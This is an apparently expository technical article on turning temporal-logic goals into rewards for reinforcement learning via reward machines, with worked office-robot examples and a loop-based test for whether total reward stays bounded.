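# Turning temporal goals into per-step rewards, and when the reward grows without limit

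## Temporal goals, rewards and the point at which a goal is settled

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent to act through trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises some tally of those numbers. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the rewards, which is awkward for many tasks because the task concerns a whole stretch of behaviour while the rewards arrive one step at a time. Computer scientists call tasks such as "bring the coffee to the office at some point" and "never break a vase" temporal goals, and often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a small formal language from program verification.

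A temporal goal, such as "coffee is eventually delivered", is either met or not, and delivering a second cup doesn't change that. A careless translation into per-step rewards can turn a goal worth at most 1 into a sum that grows for as long as the agent keeps acting. An agent that maximises this sum has a reason to continue long after the coffee has arrived. Whether this happens depends on seemingly minor choices about which steps earn a reward, how much later rewards count, and when the run stops.

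### The office robot

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a robot moves around an office floor one square at a time. It picks up coffee at one square, delivers it at another, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Four other squares are marked A, B, C and D. The robot must deliver a coffee and never break a decoration. In a variant, it must patrol forever and keep returning to square A.

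The usual model of such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the robot's square and whether it is holding coffee), a set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. For example, if the floor is slippery, "go north" may sometimes send the robot east. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know these probabilities and must learn about them by acting. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on everything that has happened so far.

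Goals concern facts such as "coffee delivered", and a labelling function connects these facts to the model by giving each step the set of basic facts that are true at that step: {delivered} when the robot reaches the office with coffee in hand, {broken} when it treads on a decoration, {at A} on square A, and the empty set most of the time. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues point out in *LTL and Beyond* that the programmer has to choose this vocabulary and, where necessary, build the function. A goal cannot refer to a fact that has no label, so a robot that scrapes the walls breaks no rule unless the programmer included a label for scrapes. The sequence of labels that a run produces, σ₀σ₁σ₂…, is its trace.

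### Eventually, always, infinitely often

Three patterns cover the robot's tasks. F stands for "finally" and G for "globally"; some authors print a diamond and a box instead.

- **F p**, an eventuality: p holds at some step. In symbols, p ∈ σᵢ for at least one i. The coffee task is F delivered.
- **G p**, an invariance: p holds at every step, so p ∈ σᵢ for all i. The decoration task is G ¬broken, where ¬ means "not".
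- **GF p**, a recurrence: p holds infinitely often. For every step i there is a step j ≥ i with p ∈ σⱼ. The patrol task is GF at-A.

The recurrence requires the robot to visit A infinitely often, but it doesn't limit the time between visits. The trace of a robot that doubles the gap after every visit meets the goal just as fully as the trace of a robot that never leaves A.

A trace that meets its goal scores 1 and any other trace scores 0. Since the floor is slippery, the same policy can produce different traces on different days, and the natural value of a policy is its average score, which is simply the probability that it meets the goal:

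J(π) = Pr(the trace produced by π meets the goal).

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines the value of a policy as the probability that it produces a trace the goal accepts. Suppose the robot has two routes to the office. A short cut over a wet floor gets it there at step 2 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it slides into a stairwell and never gets out. The corridor takes until step 20 and always works. For F delivered, the short cut has value 0.9 and the corridor has value 1. The eighteen extra steps don't lower the corridor's value, because the goal doesn't mention time.

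### Three ways to add up rewards

A learning algorithm needs a reward rₜ at each step t and a way to combine these rewards into one number, the return. The agent maximises the expected return. Three returns are in common use, and they combine the same rewards in very different ways.

| Return | Formula | Reward of 1 at every step | Single reward of 1, at step k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | infinite | 1 |
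| Discounted sum | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … with 0 < γ < 1 | 1/(1 − γ) | γᵏ |
| Long-run average | limit of (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows | 1 | 0 |

The total reward is the most literal choice of return, but it can be infinite. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives the example of a run that never ends and has a reward of 1 at every step as the reason to consider other returns. A policy that receives 1 per step then has the same return as one that receives 2, so the agent has no basis for preferring either. One way to avoid this problem is to ensure that the run eventually enters a state after which every reward is zero. The other two returns in the table also avoid it.

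Discounting multiplies each later reward by one more factor of γ. If no reward is larger than R in size, the discounted sum stays between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), however long the run lasts. The return is therefore bounded, though the bounds can be far from 0 and 1. A steady reward of 1 adds up to 100 when γ is 0.99 and to 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Discounting also favors speed. With γ = 0.99, by the arithmetic in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, even though F delivered is equally true of both runs.

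The long-run average has no such preference, and it stays between the smallest and the largest reward. Its weakness is that any finite stretch of the run vanishes from it. One payment of 1 on delivery, averaged over an endless run, comes to 0, so a robot that delivers the coffee ties with a robot that stands still all day. A translation that relies on averages has to keep paying after the delivery, which would be ruinous under a total. (Some runs have an average that swings up and down forever and never approaches a limit. Alur and colleagues therefore use the lower limit, the level below which the expected average does not keep falling by any fixed amount.)

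The discounted sum and the average are more closely related than the table suggests. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) rewrites the discounted sum as 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of the rewards, with the most weight on early steps. As γ approaches 1, the weights even out and the factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit.

### When the outcome can no longer change

In many runs, there comes a point when the goal is settled as met or failed. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a finite trace as a good prefix for a goal if every infinite continuation of it meets the goal, and as a bad prefix if no continuation does. The goal is settled as met once the trace so far is a good prefix, or as failed once it is a bad prefix. It then stays settled because the definitions cover every possible continuation.

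Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call such traces definitive prefixes. They build on a three-valued version of LTL that gives a finite trace the verdict true, false or "?". They argue that "?" is best read as the absence of a verdict, not as a third kind of truth.

A finite trace can settle an eventuality only as met and an invariance only as failed. F delivered is settled as met when the coffee arrives, but no finite trace settles it as failed, because the coffee may still arrive later. G ¬broken is settled as failed when the first decoration breaks, but no finite trace settles it as met, because a decoration may still break later.

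No finite trace settles the patrol goal, because after any finite trace the robot could stay on square A forever, which meets the goal, or avoid A forever, which fails it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a prefix "ugly" if no extension of it is good or bad, and for GF at-A every finite trace is ugly. Counting visits does not help, since even a million visits bring the robot no closer to settling the patrol goal. Amjad and colleagues point out that "at least i visits" can be confirmed for each number i by waiting for i visits, but that the recurrence goal is equivalent to all of these infinitely many goals together.

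An English sentence that combines goals can have two readings that settle at different times. "Deliver the coffee without breaking anything" may mean that the coffee must be delivered and nothing may break before then. In LTL this is ¬broken U delivered, where U stands for "until". It may instead mean that the coffee must be delivered and nothing may ever break, before or after the delivery. This is F delivered ∧ G ¬broken, where ∧ means "and".

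| Goal | Can a finite trace settle it as met? | Can a finite trace settle it as failed? |
|---|---|---|
| F delivered | yes, on delivery | no |
| G ¬broken | no | yes, on the first breakage |
| GF at-A | no | no |
| ¬broken U delivered | yes, on delivery | yes, on a breakage before delivery |
| F delivered ∧ G ¬broken | no | yes, on the first breakage |

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the "until" reading for their robot. Their reward machine, a small automaton that reads the labels and outputs the rewards, stops at the delivery, so knocking over a vase on the way back doesn't affect the robot's reward. Under the other reading, the run would have to continue after the delivery.

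The verdicts so far are based only on the trace and assume that any label can follow any other. An observer who knows the building can often reach a verdict sooner. Once the robot is in the stairwell, an observer with the floor plan knows that the coffee will never arrive, although the trace contains only empty labels and still allows a delivery. For this reason, Bollig defines verdicts relative to a model of the system, counting only the continuations that the system can produce. In one of his examples, a system at some point emits either an error signal or one other signal, and then never emits either again. Once the other signal arrives, "no error ever occurs" is settled as met, which no finite trace could establish without the model.

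A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities at first, so it cannot yet tell whether the stairwell has a way out. A reward rule that depends only on labels can never determine this. It can respond to a delivery or a breakage at the step where it happens, but it cannot detect that a delivery has become impossible. Therefore, "settled" means settled by the trace alone unless a model is mentioned.

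A deadline would change the table. If the run really ends at step 100, an undelivered coffee at that step is a failure, and a spotless record up to then is a success. Amjad and colleagues insist on distinguishing a run that is over from one that continues after observation stops. Training runs in reinforcement learning nearly always stop after some number of steps, and whoever sets up the rewards must also choose whether that stop ends the task or only interrupts the observation.

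### What to ask of a translation

Every scheme for turning a temporal goal into rewards faces the same three questions.

*Is the return bounded?* The goal's value lies between 0 and 1. A bounded return can fall outside that range, but it must stay within some fixed limits however long the run lasts.

If anything the agent does after the goal is settled changes the return, the agent still has something to gain or lose from a goal whose outcome is already fixed. For F delivered, this concerns what the robot does after the coffee has arrived. For G ¬broken, it concerns what the robot does after it has broken something. The patrol goal never settles, so this issue does not arise, and the robot always has a reason to keep moving.

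Alur and colleagues call a translation of a temporal goal into rewards optimality-preserving if every policy that maximises the new return also maximises the probability of meeting the original goal. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because the person writing the rewards does not know them. The translation may discard some policies that are optimal for the goal, such as slow ones, provided that every policy it keeps is optimal.

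It would be convenient if one answer decided the others. Two reward rules for F delivered show that it does not:

1. Pay 1 at the first delivery and nothing afterwards; use the discounted sum with γ = 0.9.
2. Pay 1 at the first delivery and charge 1 for every move after it; use the total.

Under rule 1 the return is always between 0 and 1, and nothing the robot does after the delivery affects it. But a delivery at step k is worth γᵏ, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* when comparing discounting with the plain score of 1 or 0. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73 for the short cut and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 for the corridor, so the robot crosses the wet floor and, one time in ten, ends up in the stairwell. With γ = 0.999, the robot would choose the corridor, which would return about 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the short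 cut. But if the corridor took 110 steps, its return would fall slightly below the short cut's, and the robot would cross the wet floor again.

The answers are all reversed for rule 2. The return has no lower limit, because the robot loses 1 with every move it makes after the delivery, so what it does after the goal is settled affects the return. Yet the rule preserves the optimal policies in any building where the robot can stand still. A policy's expected return is at most its probability of delivering, and a policy that delivers with the highest possible probability and then stops has an expected return equal to that probability. So every policy that maximises the expected return also maximises the chance of a delivery. In this example, such a policy takes the corridor and then parks.

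A bounded return also does not guarantee that the robot will be indifferent to what happens after the delivery. If rule 1 gave a reward for every delivery instead of only the first, its return could still never exceed 10, but the robot would have a reason to go back for a second cup.

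## From a formula to a machine that pays rewards

A reward rule that depends only on the current step cannot give a reward of 1 for the first delivery and nothing afterwards. When the robot carries a second coffee into the office, it steps off the same square with the same kind of cup as the first time, so the rule cannot tell the two deliveries apart without a record of the first. Designers supply that record by running a small automaton alongside the environment and letting the reward depend on the automaton's state as well as on the latest step.

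The translation then has five steps:

1. The designer writes the goal as a formula over the labels.
2. A program compiles the formula into an automaton, which has finitely many states and moves between them as it reads the labels of each step.
3. The learning program pairs environment states with automaton states. The pairs are the states of a larger MDP, the product.
4. The designer attaches a reward to each transition of the automaton.
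5. A standard learning algorithm searches for a good policy in the product.

Many designers skip the first two steps and draw the automaton by hand.

### Visiting the petrol station exactly once

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that the automaton is sometimes necessary, however cleverly the numbers are chosen. Their example has only two states: a car is either on the road (s₀) or at a petrol station (s₁). On the road, action a keeps it there and action b takes it to the station, from which it can drive back. Nothing is random. The car should visit the station exactly once, which in LTL is (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p holds on arrival at the station and X means "at the next step".

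A memoryless reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose some memoryless reward worked under the long-run average, so that every policy with the highest average visited the station exactly once. Take one such policy. After its single visit, the car chooses action a forever and receives R(s₀, a, s₀) at every step. The finitely many earlier steps do not affect the long-run average, so it equals R(s₀, a, s₀). But a car that never leaves the road receives the same reward at every step, so its average is just as high even though it never visits the station. This contradicts the assumption. The argument holds for any reward values, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

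The same difficulty arises with discounting. Once the car is back on the road, it faces exactly the same future rewards as at the start. If staying away from the station is the best plan from then on, it was just as good a plan at the start.

Three memory states are enough to repair the example: "no visit yet", "one visit" and "more than one visit". If the car receives 1 for every step in the middle state and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 1 if it visits exactly once and 0 if it never visits or visits more than once. Le and colleagues generalise this repair to every LTL goal.

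### The definition of a reward machine

An automaton that outputs rewards in this way is a reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set P of basic facts as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of states and u₀ ∈ U is the initial state;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, none of which belongs to U;
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F gives the next state for each state and each set of labels (2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P);
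- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward for that transition.

In their more general version, each machine state selects a reward function over environment steps, so the reward can also depend on details that have no label, such as the action.

Their machine for "deliver coffee without breaking a decoration" uses the labels "coffee", "office" and "decoration", each true when the robot is on a square of that kind. The environment state can be just the robot's square, because the machine tracks whether the robot has picked up the coffee.

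| Machine state | Labels at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | decoration | failed (in F) | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | decoration | failed (in F) | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | delivered (in F) | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |
| failed or delivered | any | unchanged | 0 |

Suppose the robot enters the office, leaves to fetch coffee, and comes back. The first time the robot enters, the machine is in u₀ and gives a reward of 0. When the robot returns with the coffee, the machine is in u₁ and gives a reward of 1, although the robot may have made the same move between the same two squares both times.

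The only transition with a reward leads into F, so the total reward for a run is 0 or 1, however long the run lasts. A second cup adds nothing. For a task with no natural end, such as the patrol, Toro Icarte and colleagues set F = ∅. The machine then never stops, and if it keeps giving rewards, whether the return stays bounded depends only on how they are added up.

Because U is finite, the machine can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. For example, it can reward the third visit to square A by using one state for each visit so far, but it cannot reward having visited A more often than B, because the difference between the two counts has no upper limit.

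### The product and the learning algorithm

The product restores the property that standard algorithms need, namely that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Its states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. If the robot takes action a in (s, u), the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability p(s′ | s, a), and the machine moves to the state that the labels of this step dictate:

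p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L is the labelling function. If u is already in F, the machine stays in u and every further reward is zero, while the environment continues as before. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. An office with 100 squares gives 200 pairs in which the coffee task is unfinished.

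Nobody has to write out the product in advance. The program only needs to keep track of the current machine state while the robot moves about. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate some way towards

r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If u′ is in F, it moves the estimate towards r alone, which builds the zero reward after F into the learning. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the last step into the office with coffee approaches 1, the one for the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. If the robot tries every action in every pair infinitely often, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy for the product. That policy is optimal for the discounted rewards,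 which may still differ from the goal.

The machine can also speed up learning. A robot that enters the office without coffee gets no reward, but the algorithm can calculate that the same step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in state u₁. After each real step, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the algorithm one such hypothetical experience for every machine state. They prove that Q-learning with a table of estimates still converges to an optimal policy.

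### Compiling a formula over finite traces

Drawing a machine by hand becomes difficult for longer goals. Camacho and colleagues instead generate reward machines from formulas, including those of LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. Their specification is a list of pairs (r : φ), each of which gives reward r at every step where the trace so far satisfies φ.

A compiler first turns each formula φ into a deterministic finite automaton, which is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies φ. The reward machine has the same states and transitions, and gives reward r whenever the next state is accepting. For several formulas, the automata run in parallel and their rewards are added. If the automata have m₁, …, mₙ states, the combined machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. In the worst case, an automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of its formula, but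 Camacho and colleagues point to existing compilers that work well in practice.

After the coffee has arrived, every longer trace still contains the delivery. Since the machine checks the formula at every step, the pair (1 : F delivered) gives a reward of 1 at the delivery and at every later step. Camacho and colleagues avoid this in their coffee example by adding a clause to the formula. The robot must avoid decorations, get the coffee and later reach the office. Under the added clause, once it has the coffee, it may be in the office only at the last step of the trace. When the robot arrives with the coffee, that step is the last one so far, so the formula holds and the machine gives the reward. One step later, the arrival is no longer the last step, so the formula is false and stays false.

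Their definition of a reward machine has no terminal set F, so the formula needs the extra clause to give the reward only once. In the later definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the designer can instead send the rewarded transition to a terminal state. Compiling the obvious formula without the clause gives a different reward from the one in the table above, even though both come from the same English sentence.

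Some LTL formulas about infinite traces also need only an ordinary finite automaton. A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, as with F delivered and ¬broken U delivered. It is safe if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, as with G ¬broken. Camacho and colleagues note that both kinds compile to finite automata with absorbing states, which the automaton never leaves. Reaching an absorbing state means that a good prefix has occurred if the formula is co-safe, or a bad prefix if it is safe. The designer can therefore use the automaton to tell when the goal is settled, and can make the absorbing state terminal.

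The goal F delivered ∧ G ¬broken is neither safe nor co-safe. It isn't safe because a run that breaks nothing but never delivers the coffee violates the goal without having a bad prefix. It isn't co-safe because a run that delivers the coffee and never breaks anything satisfies the goal without having a good prefix.

### Automata for runs that never end

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a trace according to the state it is in when the trace ends. An infinite trace has no end, so automata for infinite traces accept or reject based on what happens infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) defines the main types of these automata by marking some of their transitions.

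| Automaton | Accepts an infinite trace if | Covers every LTL goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Büchi | at least one marked transition occurs infinitely often | no |
| Deterministic Rabin | for at least one pair (B, G) of sets of transitions, those in B occur only finitely often and at least one in G occurs infinitely often | yes |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | for some choice of when and where to jump into its deterministic part, a marked transition there occurs infinitely often | yes |

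A deterministic Büchi automaton with one state can express the patrol goal GF at-A by marking the transition for being at A. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express the goal FG at-A, "from some point on, stay at A forever". A Rabin automaton can express it with one pair, where B contains the steps not at A and G contains the steps at A.

General nondeterministic Büchi automata can also express every LTL goal, but they may have several possible next states for the same labels, and the right choice can depend on future labels. A robot choosing its next action doesn't know those labels, so it would have to guess. Limit-deterministic automata keep this guessing to a minimum. The version that Hahn and colleagues use makes a single guess, when it jumps from an unmarked first part to a deterministic second part. For FG at-A, the automaton waits in its first part and then jumps, which amounts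 to guessing that the robot will never leave A again. After the jump, every step at A is marked, and any step away from A leads to a dead end.

In the product, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. A badly timed jump can make a successful run count as a failure, but a failed run never counts as a success. Hahn and colleagues recall that, for suitable automata of this type, the best policy in the product meets the original goal with the highest possible probability.

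Rabin automata require no guess, but their pairs make rewards harder to assign. An earlier method chose one pair, rewarded transitions in G and penalized transitions in B. Hahn and colleagues construct a counterexample with four cells in a square. From the starting cell, the action "go" leads to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. The agent must eventually stay forever in either neighbour and never enter the opposite corner, so it is certain to succeed if it chooses "go" once and then stays where it lands.

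The Rabin automaton has one pair for each resting place. If the designer bases the reward on only one pair, an agent that lands in the other neighbour gets no reward for resting there, so it tries again. From there, "go" leads back to the start or into the forbidden corner with equal probability. The probability x of ending up in the rewarded cell satisfies x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x, so x = ⅔. An agent that maximises the average reward therefore enters the forbidden corner one time in three, even though it could complete the task without any risk.

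A Büchi condition has only one set of marks, so the designer doesn't have to choose a pair in advance. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both use limit-deterministic Büchi automata. The marks are still not rewards. They identify the transitions that must recur forever, regardless of how long the gaps between them are.

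### Labels and machines in current practice

In the office example, a programmer can read the labels off the floor plan, but a robot with a camera has no such plan. Much recent work is about how to obtain the labels and the machine for such a robot.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer put arithmetic and data directly into the formula. A warehouse robot's condition for picking up a box might combine (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² with a particular item number and a weight below 10. The method replaces each such condition with a single letter and compiles the resulting LTLf formula into a finite automaton. During training, a general-purpose logic solver determines which letters are true at each step, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate labelling function for every task. To keep the solver's work manageable, the method excludes formulas that compare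 a variable's value at one step with its value at the next.

Another approach is to learn the labelling function from examples. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on correctly labelled recorded runs. The agent then uses the classifier's predictions to track the machine state and compute its own rewards for new tasks.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the machine from an English description and a vision-language model to label the camera images. In 114 of 120 trials, the generated machine behaved exactly like an expert's on every trace. The other six machines were malformed. The team used the expert machines for policy training, so those results mainly test the labels.

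A false "office" label in state u₁ would end the coffee run with a reward of 1 even though no coffee was delivered. To limit the effect of such labelling errors, Parac and colleagues track a probability for each machine state instead of trusting every label. They tested this in a grid task that requires visiting six objects in a set color order, with 2% of the labels flipped at random. The agent that tracked probabilities succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent that trusted every label. In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% of the time with correct ones.

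### The payments remain a choice

An automaton determines which differences between histories can affect the reward, but the designer still chooses the amounts. Without changing the coffee automaton's states or transitions, the designer could add a penalty of 1 for breaking a decoration, or give a reward of 1 for every step in u₁ to encourage the robot to pick up the coffee. The second change would give the robot a reason to carry the cup around and never deliver it.

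Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, ran into a similar problem in a simulation. They use signal temporal logic, which extends temporal formulas to measured quantities and time limits, as in "the cart stays left of the center for 300 steps". These formulas trigger the reward machines' transitions, but the researchers write the machines by hand because, they argue, automatic translation tends to produce automata too large to interpret.

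In one of their tasks, a cart must balance a pole while moving first to region A and then to region B, where it should stay. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart has reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some of the trained agents reached A and stayed there, collecting about 800 in total, while successful ones collected about 3,000. Moving on would have earned more reward, so these agents had not found the best policy, but the 2 per step made stopping halfway attractive. A second machine fixed this by ending the episode whenever the cart stayed on the left for too long, and all ten training runs then reached about 3,000.

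In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) start from the same logic but derive the machine from the formula. Goals such as "whenever the robot leaves the zone, it returns within one second" require the machine to store clock readings, and several deadlines can be running at once. The list of readings could grow without limit, so they fix its length and treat any overflow as a failure. They also choose the reward and the discount factor together so that no run's return can exceed 1, and a policy whose expected return is 1 meets the goal with probability 1. The cart-pole machine's total reward is limited to 5,000 only because its runs stop after 500 steps. In a longer run, the same machine would give more reward for the same achievement.

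## How loops in a reward machine let reward grow without limit

The cart-pole machine can keep rewarding steps in region B because a step that stays in B leaves the machine in the same state. The same fault can be harder to see in a machine with many states. The number of states is finite, so a long run must keep returning to earlier ones, and the agent may be able to collect again whatever reward it received between two visits to the same state. Whether the total reward stays bounded therefore depends on the machine's loops.

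### The zero-loop criterion

Consider a simple reward machine, where the reward depends only on the machine state and the labels of the current step. A loop is a sequence of transitions that starts and ends in the same state, and its sum is the sum of the rewards along it. A loop is reachable if some trace takes the machine from u₀ to a state on it. Write Sₙ = r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ for the running total after n steps, and suppose that any set of labels can follow any other. Then, over all traces:

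- the running total has an upper limit exactly when no reachable loop has a positive sum;
- it has a lower limit exactly when no reachable loop has a negative sum;
- it is bounded in both directions exactly when every reachable loop sums to zero.

To prove the first claim, suppose that the rewards on some reachable loop sum to c > 0 and that the agent collects a total reward of a on the way to the loop. After k rounds of the loop, the running total is a + kc, which exceeds any limit once k is large enough.

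Now suppose that no reachable loop has a positive sum. Let m be the number of states in the machine, and let R be the largest absolute value of any reward. A path with m or more transitions must visit some state twice. The stretch between the two visits is a loop with a sum of zero or less, so removing it leaves a path from u₀ to the same final state with a total at least as high. Repeating this eventually leaves a path with fewer than m transitions. The total reward on that path is at most (m − 1)R, so the original path's total is too.

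Reversing the sign of every reward proves the second claim, and the first two claims together imply the third. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses the same cut on paths through the product and also relies on the cut preserving the last state.

The criterion permits non-zero rewards. A run can take a transition at most once if that transition is not on a loop, so the reward for the coffee cannot make the total grow without limit if the machine can never return to the state before the delivery. Rewards on a loop are also safe if they add up to zero around the loop, as potential-based progress bonuses do. If the robot receives 1 for picking up a cup and loses 1 for putting it back, the running total can alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The total stays bounded, but it never approaches a limit, so the infinite sum is undefined.

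A machine may also limit the total reward on one side only. The rule that subtracted 1 from the robot's reward for every move after the delivery creates loops with negative sums and none with positive sums, so the total has an upper limit but no lower one.

The proof works only for finite machines. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to reward machines, so a machine's full configuration is its state plus the current counter values. If a counter goes up with every delivery, the machine can give a reward of 1 per delivery forever without repeating a configuration, so there is no loop for the proof to cut.

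### The same loop under the other returns

Suppose a robot starting from the office takes 20 steps to fetch and deliver a coffee, and receives any reward on the last step. One reward machine gives a reward of 1 for the first delivery only, and another gives 1 for every delivery. If the robot keeps making deliveries, its returns are as follows.

| Return | Pays for the first delivery | Pays for every delivery |
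|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | infinite |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | 0.98 | 49.5 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0.05 |

With γ = 0.9, the fault is hard to notice because all the later cups together add less than 0.02, but with γ = 0.999 they are worth about fifty times as much as the first cup. A designer who raises γ so that the robot will take the safe corridor also raises the value of every positive loop in the machine.

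If a loop gives a reward of r > 0 at every step, the long-run average is at most r and the discounted sum is at most r/(1 − γ), a bound that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards on a loop vary and sum to c over its L steps, the average is c/L, and the discounted sum is close to c/(L(1 − γ)) when γ is near 1.

A machine whose loops all sum to zero behaves differently as γ rises. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

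r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = (1 − γ)(S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …).

The weights on the right, (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, add up to 1, so the discounted sum is a weighted average of the running totals and lies within their bounds. If the running total always stays between 0 and 1, so does the discounted sum, for every γ. The zero-loop criterion therefore also helps a designer who never uses the plain total, because it identifies the machines whose discounted return stays within the same bounds however close γ gets to 1.

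Discounting can still give the agent a reason to repeat a loop whose rewards sum to zero. With γ = 0.9, if a loop gives a reward of 1 at once and −1 ten steps later, the discounted return from one round is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The total return stays bounded however many times the agent repeats the loop.

A machine that meets the criterion is useless under the long-run average because its running total of reward stays within fixed limits, so every trace averages 0 and all policies score the same. This is why Le, Wagner and colleagues' machine for the petrol station has to violate the criterion.

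Bounds on the discounted sum are easy to compute, but deciding whether it can equal an exact value can be very hard. In *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) ask whether some infinite sequence of two given rewards has a discounted sum of exactly t. No general method for answering this is known. For discount factors of at least ½, the question is easy if the two rewards can appear in any order, but it can become hard again if an automaton restricts their order.

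### Checking a machine

The check has three steps. In the first, the designer runs the automaton for the goal alongside the reward machine and works with pairs of states, one from each. The designer needs both because a reward machine records the rewards it gives, which may not show whether the goal is settled.

1. **Mark the settled states.** A pair is settled if the goal automaton accepts every continuation from it, or accepts none. For a deterministic Büchi automaton, a graph search is enough. It accepts no continuation if no loop containing a marked transition is reachable, and every continuation if no loop without a marked transition is reachable.
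2. **List the non-zero rewards on transitions between settled states.** Each one changes the return after the outcome is fixed. It matters to the agent's choices only if different continuations pay different amounts.
3. **Search for non-zero loops.** The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, does this with the rewards as distances.

To look for positive loops, Bellman–Ford stores the highest total reward found so far on any path to each state. This total starts at 0 for the initial state and at minus infinity for the others. In each round, the algorithm checks every transition and raises a state's total if the transition leads to it with a higher one. Without a positive loop, some best path to each of the m states has at most m − 1 transitions, so all the totals are final after m − 1 rounds. If a total still rises in round m, there is a positive loop, and tracing the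 last improvements backwards recovers it. A second search with the sign of every reward reversed finds negative loops.

Steps 2 and 3 detect different faults. Step 2 detects a single bonus for returning to the charger after the delivery, even though the total reward stays bounded. Step 3 detects a patrol machine that gives reward for each visit to A, even though the patrol goal never settles.

### Two machines for the coffee task

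One reward machine by Toro Icarte and colleagues, which we can call the one-cup machine, gives a reward of 1 on delivery and then stops. Changing one entry in its table, so that delivery leads back to u₀ ("no coffee yet") instead of to a terminal state, turns it into a refill machine. A designer could easily draw it that way, since the robot's hands are empty again after delivery. The goal of both machines is to deliver a coffee before breaking any decoration.

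| Check | One-cup machine | Refill machine |
|---|---|---|
| Settled states | delivered, failed | failed; also u₀ and u₁ once a coffee has arrived |
| Non-zero rewards between settled states | none | 1 for every delivery after the first |
| Highest loop sum | 0 | 1, on u₀ → u₁ → u₀ |
| Lowest loop sum | 0 | 0 |
| Running total over all traces | 0 or 1 | from 0 upwards, without limit |

In the one-cup machine, every loop stays in one state and earns a reward of 0. Bellman–Ford gives a value of 1 for "delivered" and 0 for the other three states, so the total reward can't exceed 1. This is a tighter limit than the proof's general bound, (m − 1)R, which is 3 here.

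The refill machine shows why step 1 needs the goal automaton. The machine can be in u₀ whether the robot has delivered no cups or a hundred. Pairing it with the goal automaton separates "u₀ before any delivery" from "u₀ after a delivery", so the reward for the second cup appears on a transition between settled states.

A machine compiled from the obvious formula, without the extra clause that Camacho and colleagues add, has an even shorter loop that lets reward grow without limit. It gives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the state after the delivery.

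### Repeating the check on the product

The analysis so far allows any labels to follow any others. A real building restricts which sequences of labels can occur, so if a model of the building is available, the designer can repeat the loop search on the product of the reward machine and that model. The product is also the right place to check machines whose rewards depend on actions or other details that the labels don't capture.

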